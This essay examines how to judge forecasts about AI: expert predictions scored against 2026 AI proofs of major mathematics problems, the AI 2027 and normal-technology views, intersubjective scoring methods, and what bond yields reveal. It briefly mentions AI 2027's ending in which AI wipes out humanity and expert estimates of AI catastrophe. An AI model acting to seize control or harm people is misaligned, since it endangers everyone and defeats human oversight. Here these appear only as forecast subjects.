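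AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't pay the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the institute also requires publication and then a wait of at least two years. FRI's rules require a report of a solution, not a prize, so the institute could satisfy them sooner. If it says nothing until it awards the prize, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" and the median expert's 10% will score an excellent 0.01, even though AI had solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 deadline leaves enough time for the two-year wait if the proof is published soon.

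A "yes" is five times as probable under a 50% forecast as under a 10% one, so a reader who had thought the hopeful and doubtful experts equally likely to be right about AI and mathematics should now be about 83% confident in the hopeful ones.

The reasons they gave are more informative than the score. Hopeful experts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. AI solved it 20 months later, but the system was OpenAI's, not DeepMind's. Doubtful experts often wrote that these problems need deep new ideas, which the language models of the time couldn't produce. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design, but results since then have gone against that argument.

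In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he never expected even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, to be settled in his lifetime. OpenAI's model proved it in October. Researchers found many familiar ideas in that proof, but Alpöge and Claude's proof looked completely different to Keating at first glance.

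### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

We can't use one surprise in mathematics to choose between broad views of AI's future unless people who hold those views say beforehand what they expect. Two groups have done so in some detail. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027, then AI research, and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work.

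Later in 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint statement of what they agree on. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests soon, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that if such AI arrived and spread in the next few years, it would not be normal. High test scores are therefore about as likely under one view as under the other. Better evidence would be whether AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and how fast it changes the rest of the economy.

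The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts in both directions. When Lifland and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025, they found that progress on numerical measures had been very roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace an AI company's programmers was late 2029, well after the date in the scenario. By April he had moved it up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts only slightly earlier.

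A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

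They changed their minds because the evaluation group METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its AI was improving about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If progress would otherwise have continued at the old rate, AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 2^0.8, or 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4.

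Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from METR's published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. People who are already very worried about AI disagree over how much to revise their views. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are only now reacting to things they should have taken into account months ago.

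The martingale property implies that a consistent forecaster's estimates should move in both directions over time, so the changes to the dates in *AI 2027* don't in themselves count against it. But a forecaster who keeps revising can end up close to the truth whatever happens, so the fair way to score *AI 2027* is on the dates it gave in April 2025, with each later update scored separately.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their view, or at least its emphasis. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think people and institutions will determine how soon this affects everyone else. They also see AI making more progress on work that can be checked than on open-ended work.

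A proof in Lean is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so the Riemann hypothesis fits this view well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow adoption, not slow invention, from the beginning, so it's a bit unfair to object that almost any achievement would now fit their view. It would be hard to defend if AI quickly transformed how hospitals, courts and factories work. Perhaps the best evidence against it so far is the AI companies' revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected. But customers can pay for AI without reorganising their work around it.

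Whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 would be a real test of the two worldviews. Suppose someone from the *AI 2027* camp gives this a 60% chance and someone who sees AI as a normal technology gives it 5%. If it happens, the result favours the first person by a factor of 12. If it doesn't, it favours the second by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. But the milestone depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and outsiders can't see that, so they may have to rely on another report with the key evidence removed.

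### From pace to sign

Results like these count against anyone who thought AI would develop slowly. They don't support pessimists over optimists, because many people in both groups predicted rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and some of the same people talk about curing all diseases.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and AI wipes out humanity, while in the other they slow down and people stay in control. Both endings share the same account of AI's progress until the story splits, so even if every prediction before the split came true, we still wouldn't know which ending to expect.

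FRI's conditional forecasts give a rough idea of how little a surprise about pace should change a person's view of net effect. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and forecast US life expectancy in 2100 at 85 and 95 years. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and this year's news raises someone's probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%. The expected risk becomes

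0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%,

up from 3.6%. Expected life expectancy rises from 87 years to 89. AI now looks both more dangerous and more useful, and whether that is good news on balance depends on how much weight the person gives to each.

Fast progress undermines some forecasts of AI's net effect. Someone who was optimistic only because they thought AI would never do much has lost that reason, and so has someone who was pessimistic because they thought companies were wasting fortunes on something useless. Both now have to consider what very capable AI would do, and either could end up optimistic or pessimistic.

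Another argument is that speed is itself dangerous because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills huge numbers of people. But the argument also assumes that safety research and governments won't speed up enough to keep pace, which the evidence on AI's abilities doesn't establish.

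### Does short-run skill carry over?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the general case against relying on track records in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that probabilities of extinction by AI are subjective guesses, because forecasters have no suitable reference class for such an event and no established theory to calculate its probability from. They also argued that skill on ordinary questions does not make these guesses trustworthy. Forecasters earn their reputations on events that resemble past ones, and someone who badly overestimates very small risks can still get excellent scores.

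Squared-error scoring penalizes small overestimates of rare events very little. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. If many unrelated events each had a 0.38% chance, a forecaster who gave every one of them 3% would lose on average only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, more per question than one who gave 0.38%. Over a thousand questions that adds up to about 0.7, which is less than a forecaster would lose on a single question by giving Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

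Researchers could still test for the error directly, using questions about very unlikely events. If the true rate were 0.38%, it would take about 160 questions, on average, for the results to favour it over 3% by 20 to 1, or about 80 to favour 3% if that were the true rate. FRI says it is working on ways to improve forecasts of such events. But a forecaster who showed skill with floods or bank failures might still judge a technology with no precedent poorly.

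FRI accepts that short-run accuracy is only limited evidence about whose long-run forecasts to believe. Ezra Karger argues that experts and accurate forecasters may both be wrong about extinction, but that a policy debate needs some set of probabilities to start from, because otherwise people can't see how much they disagree. Officials will also act on some view of the risk whether or not anyone writes a number down. These are good reasons to publish forecasts, but they don't make a 3% forecast any more reliable than Narayanan and Kapoor say it is. The two sides may not be so far apart, since Narayanan co-wrote FRI's paper on LEAP, whose questions are mostly about things that people will be able to check.

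Near-term results are more useful for testing the reasons behind a long-run forecast than for deciding which forecaster to trust. If Ben's 0.12% rests on a belief that AI can't do original work, the proofs of 2026 should make him raise that number, perhaps by a lot. If it rests instead on a belief that governments would step in before AI could kill everyone, the proofs give him little reason to change it, and he should watch what governments do.

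## Scoring forecasts when no answer will arrive

Near-term results can test some of the reasons behind a forecast for 2100, but most people making one today won't live to see its Brier score. Researchers have therefore looked for scores they can calculate straight away. Most are intersubjective, which means they compare a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome.

### Predicting the other team

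Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with good track records and splitting them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster answers the same question with a number, and the organiser pays forecasters more the closer they came to the other team's median. If that median is 6%, someone who said 4% has a squared distance of 0.0004 and can be paid the same day.

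Forecasters have to guess what the other team will say. If they expect that team to research the question carefully, their best guess is whatever careful research suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. But if all three know that one of them always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, the other two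 can win only by doing it too.

People who study AI risk closely don't agree on how large it is. After eight weeks of argument, one group in FRI's debate still put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

Private information is a problem for reciprocal scoring even when everyone starts from the same prior. Suppose everyone gives a disaster a 10% chance. Each person then looks privately for a warning sign, which they have a 60% chance of seeing if the disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who sees the sign should raise their forecast to 25%. But if the other team's members don't share what they saw, their median will be 25% if the disaster is coming and about 5% if it isn't. The person who saw the sign should therefore expect a median of about 10%, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for reporting that instead of 25%. If a large team pools what its members saw, its median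 will be near 100% if the disaster is coming and near 0% if it isn't, so the best guess returns to 25%. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share information freely.

They also worry about laziness and cheating, since friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes an experiment with a related method. People who played a simple game repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they were less honest than people who got a flat fee.

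### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, people gave a best guess and four other points to show their uncertainty. The researchers randomly split them into three groups and promised one group prizes for forecasts close to the outcome, another prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third a lottery unrelated to accuracy. The table shows errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

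| Group | People | Median error of best guess | Median error of all five points | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two scored groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group's. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse on the measure that combines all five points, but that measure is a poor test because a forecaster would score best by giving the same number five times.

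Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters rather than a group like themselves, which made it easier to treat the panel as a stand-in for the truth. The instructions also told them that being accurate was the best way to win. The questions were about the next few weeks, and participants could see past data with one click. The experiment shows that people will make an effort when someone scores them against a respected panel, but not that the panel would be right about 2100.

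For the second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government never adopted. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

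The teams may have agreed because they were right or because they had read the same research. Astral Codex Ten compared the teams' ranking with what seemed to be the best published study and found the ranking broadly reasonable. It added that even a perfect match would not have been impressive, since the forecasters could have found the same study and copied it.

The forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be checked. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance to more than 300,000. About 317,000 people had died by late September. Anyone who had forecast that many deaths would have lost money under reciprocal scoring.

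In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that their reported beliefs had sometimes differed from their true ones, by about 15% on average. Some thought the other team would be biased, and some thought they knew things the other team didn't.

### Answers more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works for questions with a few fixed answers, such as whether AI will be net harmful or net beneficial. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each one. Everyone who chose an answer then gets its information score:

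information score = ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% answer "net harmful" and the predicted share was 20%. They each score ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The 70% who answer "net beneficial", against a prediction of 80%, score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards people for predicting the shares well.

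This can reward honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. If everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 40% or 10% of people who study AI will find it harmful, someone who studies it and finds it harmful should then consider 40% four times as likely as 10%, and expect 34% of people to agree. Someone who finds it beneficial will expect only 22% to call it harmful. People who find AI harmful therefore expect others to underestimate how common their view is, so they expect that answer to score well. In this example, they expect to score 0.17 by telling the truth and −0.12 by lying.

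In the example, everyone began with the same two possibilities and the same odds. Prelec's method needs this common prior, but whether Ana and Ben share one is what's in dispute. Without it, honesty can lower a forecaster's expected score. A worried forecaster might think that only 15% of people will answer "net harmful", but that others have been misled by the news and will predict 20%. That forecaster expects to score ln(0.15/0.20), or −0.29, for telling the truth and ln(0.85/0.80), or +0.06, for lying. Lehmann notes that people in existing datasets often have very different priors, and that no study using the serum has reported checking for this.

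A high score isn't evidence that an answer is true either. "Net harmful" could be more common than respondents predicted because they have noticed a real danger, or because they underestimated how pessimistic others were. Lehmann describes a study that applied the serum to experts' long-term energy forecasts. Experts who expected the oil price to rise by 11–25% would have scored well, and so would those who expected 51% or more. Those in between would have scored badly, though no sensible measure of accuracy would rank the middle range below both of the others.

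In most experiments with the serum, researchers tell participants that honest answers earn more, without explaining how the scoring works. This works quite well. In one experiment, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. When researchers told them that a scoring system would reward the truth, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Forecasters of AI risk mostly seem to be honest already, so rewarding honesty wouldn't do much to show who is right.

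Another method, choice-matching, ties the unanswerable question to one that will have an answer. Someone who calls AI net harmful also makes a forecast for, say, 2030. Their pay depends partly on the accuracy of that forecast and partly on the accuracy of the 2030 forecasts made by everyone else who called AI net harmful. If people expect those who share their long-run view to make the best near-term forecasts, they should report that view honestly. But this requires people with different long-run views to make different near-term forecasts. In the XPT, those most and least worried about AI made similar short-term forecasts, so their pay would hardly have depended on which long-run view they chose.

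### Paying by the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which the last forecast stands in for the truth. People arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The organiser pays people according to how far they moved the market towards the final forecast. If someone moves it from *a* to *b* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

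*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

Someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% gains about 0.085 if it closes at 25% and loses about 0.037 if it closes at 10%. Repeating the previous forecast scores zero.

Early forecasters might exaggerate to sway later ones, but one person's influence mostly fades once enough others have added what they know. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people follow them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that when enough people follow, each forecaster does best by being honest, provided that the others are honest too.

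Their proof assumes that people share a common prior and that their information is independent given the truth. Forecasters of AI risk have read many of the same papers, so they don't meet the second condition either. Suppose the market stands at 20% when Ben arrives, and he expects the last forecaster to agree with Ana. If he moves the market to his own 0.12% and it closes at 20%, he loses 0.85, ten times what the forecaster above gained. He would do better to leave it at 20%, and the market would then look like a consensus for Ana's view.

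Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and Lehmann describes two on simpler versions of the idea. In the first, people traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but many participants failed a test on the rules. In the second, which had only 78 participants, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

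Astral Codex Ten suggests a chain of markets that ends in a real outcome. A market in 2095 would predict the result in 2100, a market in 2090 would predict the 2095 market's price, and so on back to today. Traders would wait only five years for their money. For a question about extinction, though, nobody would be alive to collect on the last market if the answer was "yes".

### Forecasts that can't all be right

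Consistency checks look for forecasts that break the rules of probability, so they don't depend on anyone else's opinion. In the June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people for giving impossible answers to at least two questions, such as a 25% chance that a number would be below 600 but only a 5% chance that it would be below 700.

Now suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that humans will go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Extinction caused by AI is one kind of extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction in general. Changing both forecasts to 2.5% would improve the forecaster's total Brier score whatever happens:

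| By 2100 | Score for 3% and 2% | Score for 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |
| Extinction from another cause | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |

The gains are small, but they are certain, and the forecaster can know about them today.

Ana and Ben could both pass every such check, because any probability of an AI catastrophe is consistent as long as a person's other forecasts fit with it. These checks can identify careless forecasters, but they can't show which of two careful forecasters who started from different priors is more accurate.

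### Who read the other forecasters best

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the XPT used a form of reciprocal scoring, with bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk.

These people may simply have been better forecasters, in which case their lower estimates deserve more weight. Some evidence suggests that the two skills go together. Lehmann describes a study that scored forecasters in two earlier tournaments against the crowd on questions that were still open. Combining these scores with past results predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than past results alone. But the scores against the crowd worked very well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other.

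The other reading is that low forecasters had an easier task. People tend to assume others think as they do, so forecasters whose own view is near the median will guess it well. If the median forecast is 1%, nobody can be more than one percentage point below it, but a worried forecaster can easily be 20 points above. If a low forecaster and a worried one are equally skilled and both lean towards their own view, the worried one's guess about the others will be much further off, at least in percentage points. Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They may have done so because they spend time with other worried people, in which case their error is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

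The second reading seems more likely. If skill explained the lower estimates, the participants who gave them should also have been more accurate on the XPT's short-run questions. FRI found no such link, though it could have missed a weak one. FRI could test this further by comparing worried and unworried participants whose own forecasts were equally far from the median.

### When a share of votes became a probability

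LEAP's first question about the pace of AI was also intersubjective. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI initially reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow Bouchard, 2025) compared this to an election in which a candidate is likely to get 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

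The blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. In a slightly simplified version of titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. FRI scores the answer by squared error, so the expert should report the average:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

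The error can also be in the other direction. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 5% chance, because 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% is about 23%. The share equals the probability if the expert is certain that the whole panel will judge correctly.

Nobody knows how many experts did this calculation. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question, and others may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. By early December 2025, FRI had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but how the experts understood it when they answered is still unknown.

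FRI asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but FRI can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks colleagues will say. Titotal replied that one question can't separate the two, because someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will vote at random. Titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions about the votes, which FRI could score. Titotal also accepted that the error affected one question out of 18 and didn't undermine the report's main findings.

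### Wrong together

The main objection to intersubjective scores is that a panel whose members share a worldview can score well even if they are all wrong. Two teams of people like Ben would get almost perfect scores by forecasting about 0.12%, and so would two teams of people like Ana by forecasting 20%.

Mixing the two doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of panel still strongly affects what counts as a good forecast. If the 22 people in FRI's eight-week debate had tried to predict their own group's final median, the winning answer would have been 2.2%, a figure halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant that hardly any of them believed. Replacing one sceptic with another concerned participant would have raised the winning answer to 2.4% or more, and the opposite swap would have lowered it to 2% or less.

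Excellent forecasters can also be wrong together. The XPT's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Scored against their median, a forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of (0.50 − 0.023)², or about 0.23, and a forecast of 2.3% would have received none. AI succeeded, so the actual Brier penalties were 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.95 for the 2.3% forecast.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) support intersubjective scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's forecasts. But they call these scores a "silver standard", below the gold standard of real outcomes, and say that researchers should treat them warily. They would trust such a score only if it made forecasts less erratic or less biased, or helped predict outcomes that can be checked. They propose asking forecasters two versions of every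 long-run question, one about the outcome and one about another team's median forecast. Forecasters would get feedback on the second within days, and researchers could later compare the two scores on questions that do get answers.

That is a good plan for questions about the next few years. If reciprocal scores for 2030 match real accuracy, we can reasonably rely on them for 2035. The plan helps much less with 2100, because people can share a mistake about the distant future that has no effect on their near-term forecasts. Astral Codex Ten is enthusiastic about reciprocal scoring but doubts that it would win over the public, who could distrust a panel of forecasters for the same reasons they distrust ordinary experts.

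Another version reduces the influence of whoever picks the panel. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe work on China policy in which forecasters learn to predict what each of four schools of thought would say. For AI, forecasters would predict the concerned group's median and the sceptics' median separately, so the targets would no longer depend on how many of each the organiser had invited. A forecaster could do well only by understanding both sides. Forecasters who did well would be worth listening to, but they would still have to decide which side to believe.

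## Market prices and bets

Intersubjective scores depend heavily on who picks the panel, whereas anyone with money can trade in a financial market. People who trade on mistaken beliefs tend to lose money. The price of a 30-year bond depends partly on what buyers expect over the next 30 years, so if investors thought AI would transform the world in that time, long-term interest rates should reflect it.

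### Why a boom and a catastrophe both raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply this idea to the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or save it. Write *C*₀ for what they consume this year, *C*₁ for next year, and *u*′(*C*) for how much an extra dollar is worth to them at that level of consumption. If they save the dollar at a real rate *r*, they will have 1 + *r* dollars next year. That money is useful only if they survive, which has a probability of 1 − *δ*, and they value it a little less because they are impatient, at a yearly rate *ρ*. They are content with their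 savings when

*u*′(*C*₀) = (1 + *r*) × (1 − *δ*)/(1 + *ρ*) × *u*′(*C*₁).

A common assumption is that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the equation becomes

1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)/(1 − *δ*),

which for small numbers is roughly *r* = *ρ* + *g* + *δ*. More generally, economists divide *g* by a number *σ*, which measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. Estimates of *σ* usually run from 0.2 to 2, and the table uses 1.

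| What investors expect | Impatience *ρ* | Growth *g* | Yearly chance of extinction *δ* | Real rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| A boom | 1% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| Growing danger | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 30% | 0% | 31% |

A real interest rate of 5% could mean that investors expect a healthy boom, or that they see a 3% chance of extinction every year, which compounds to a 60% chance over 30 years. Interest rates may therefore show how large an effect investors expect from AI, but, like Silver's Richter scale, they don't show whether investors expect that effect to be good or bad.

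Stock prices don't reliably show whether investors expect AI to do good or harm. Fear of extinction should lower share prices, because extinction would make shares worthless. But faster growth might raise or lower them, because companies would earn more while higher interest rates would make those future earnings worth less today.

### How much probability could be hidden in a bond price

In the 2023 post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Real rates have risen since. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that the 30-year US rate was 3.19% on 23 November and that the 10-year rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year. By 2 December the 10-year rate was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to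 2.91%* (2026).

These figures rule out less than they may seem to. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth nothing if everyone is dead by then, and almost nothing to people who have become enormously rich. If investors assign probability *p* to one of these outcomes happening by then, they should pay about 1 − *p* times the normal price. With a normal rate of 2%, the 30-year rate *r* would satisfy 1 + *r* = 1.02 × (1 − *p*)^(−1/30).

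| Chance of extinction or enormous wealth within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

Today's real rate is clearly too low for investors to be nearly certain of either outcome. It would fit a 30% chance if the rate without AI would have been 2%. If that rate would have been 3%, there is almost no increase for AI to explain. Real rates can also be high without transformative AI, as in January 2000, when the 10-year rate reached 4.41%.

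Real interest rates are even less useful for comparing Ana's and Ben's forecasts. If every investor agreed with Ana that there is a 20% chance of extinction by 2100, with the risk spread evenly over the years, real rates would be only about 0.3 percentage points higher than if every investor agreed with Ben.

Basil Halperin, one of the paper's three authors, accepts part of this limitation. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he describes the test as a simple gut check against extreme growth arriving soon, and says 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. The economists in FRI's survey expected growth of only about 3.5% even with rapid AI progress, so interest rates that reflected their forecast would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

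### When growth might not raise rates

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates. This supports the formula linking growth to real rates when changes in growth are ordinary, but none of these countries had a growth forecast of 30%.

The theory also has exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If growth brings new goods, an extra dollar could stay valuable however rich people become, so they would have no reason to save less. In that case, fear of extinction would still raise rates, and a rise would be bad news.

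Inequality can reverse the result too. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In that paper's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates could rise to 10–16%. Because reasonable assumptions can lead to either result, little can be inferred from the level of interest rates alone.

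### What bonds do when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoid the problem of the normal rate by looking at changes. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise.) Because other news also moves bonds, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce changes as large.

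Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. When yields are measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, a result this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure is 13%.

Splitting the releases by how forecasts moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes the result clearer. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when the site's median date for general AI moved earlier, but showed no clear change around the other 13, when it moved later. This makes coincidence a less likely explanation, though 17 events is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi had found the same average fall in their 2025 version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

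Under the simple formula, news that AI is progressing faster should have raised yields. If the formula is right, the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of 1.5 points in forecast growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It's hard to believe that investors thought an extreme outcome was that likely when ChatGPT came out, or that AI progress has since wiped out most of the growth they expected.

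Changes in extinction risk can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that pay out on the same day would both be worthless if humanity went extinct, so a change in that risk shouldn't affect their relative price. But their relative price did change around the releases, at least for longer-term bonds.

Other economists have suggested how good news about AI could lower yields:

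- In Maresca's model, AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.
- Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI's gains go to wealthy households, which save much of them and push rates down.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth would bring in far more tax than extra spending, making government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt.

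Andrews and Farboodi note that the price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't change around the releases, which counts somewhat against the last explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That might fit the explanations based on inequality, since closed models keep more of the profit within a few companies.

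The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It doesn't show whether they welcome it, because the fall in yields could mean they expect less growth, less danger, or more growth for the rich.

### Other reasons for rates to move

Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks the recent rise in interest rates may mean that investors expect AI to bring a productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). But AI can also raise rates even if no one expects it to transform the world. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that AI companies and governments are both borrowing heavily, which raises the cost of borrowing for everyone. Traders in late November also thought the US central bank would almost certainly raise its rate in December.

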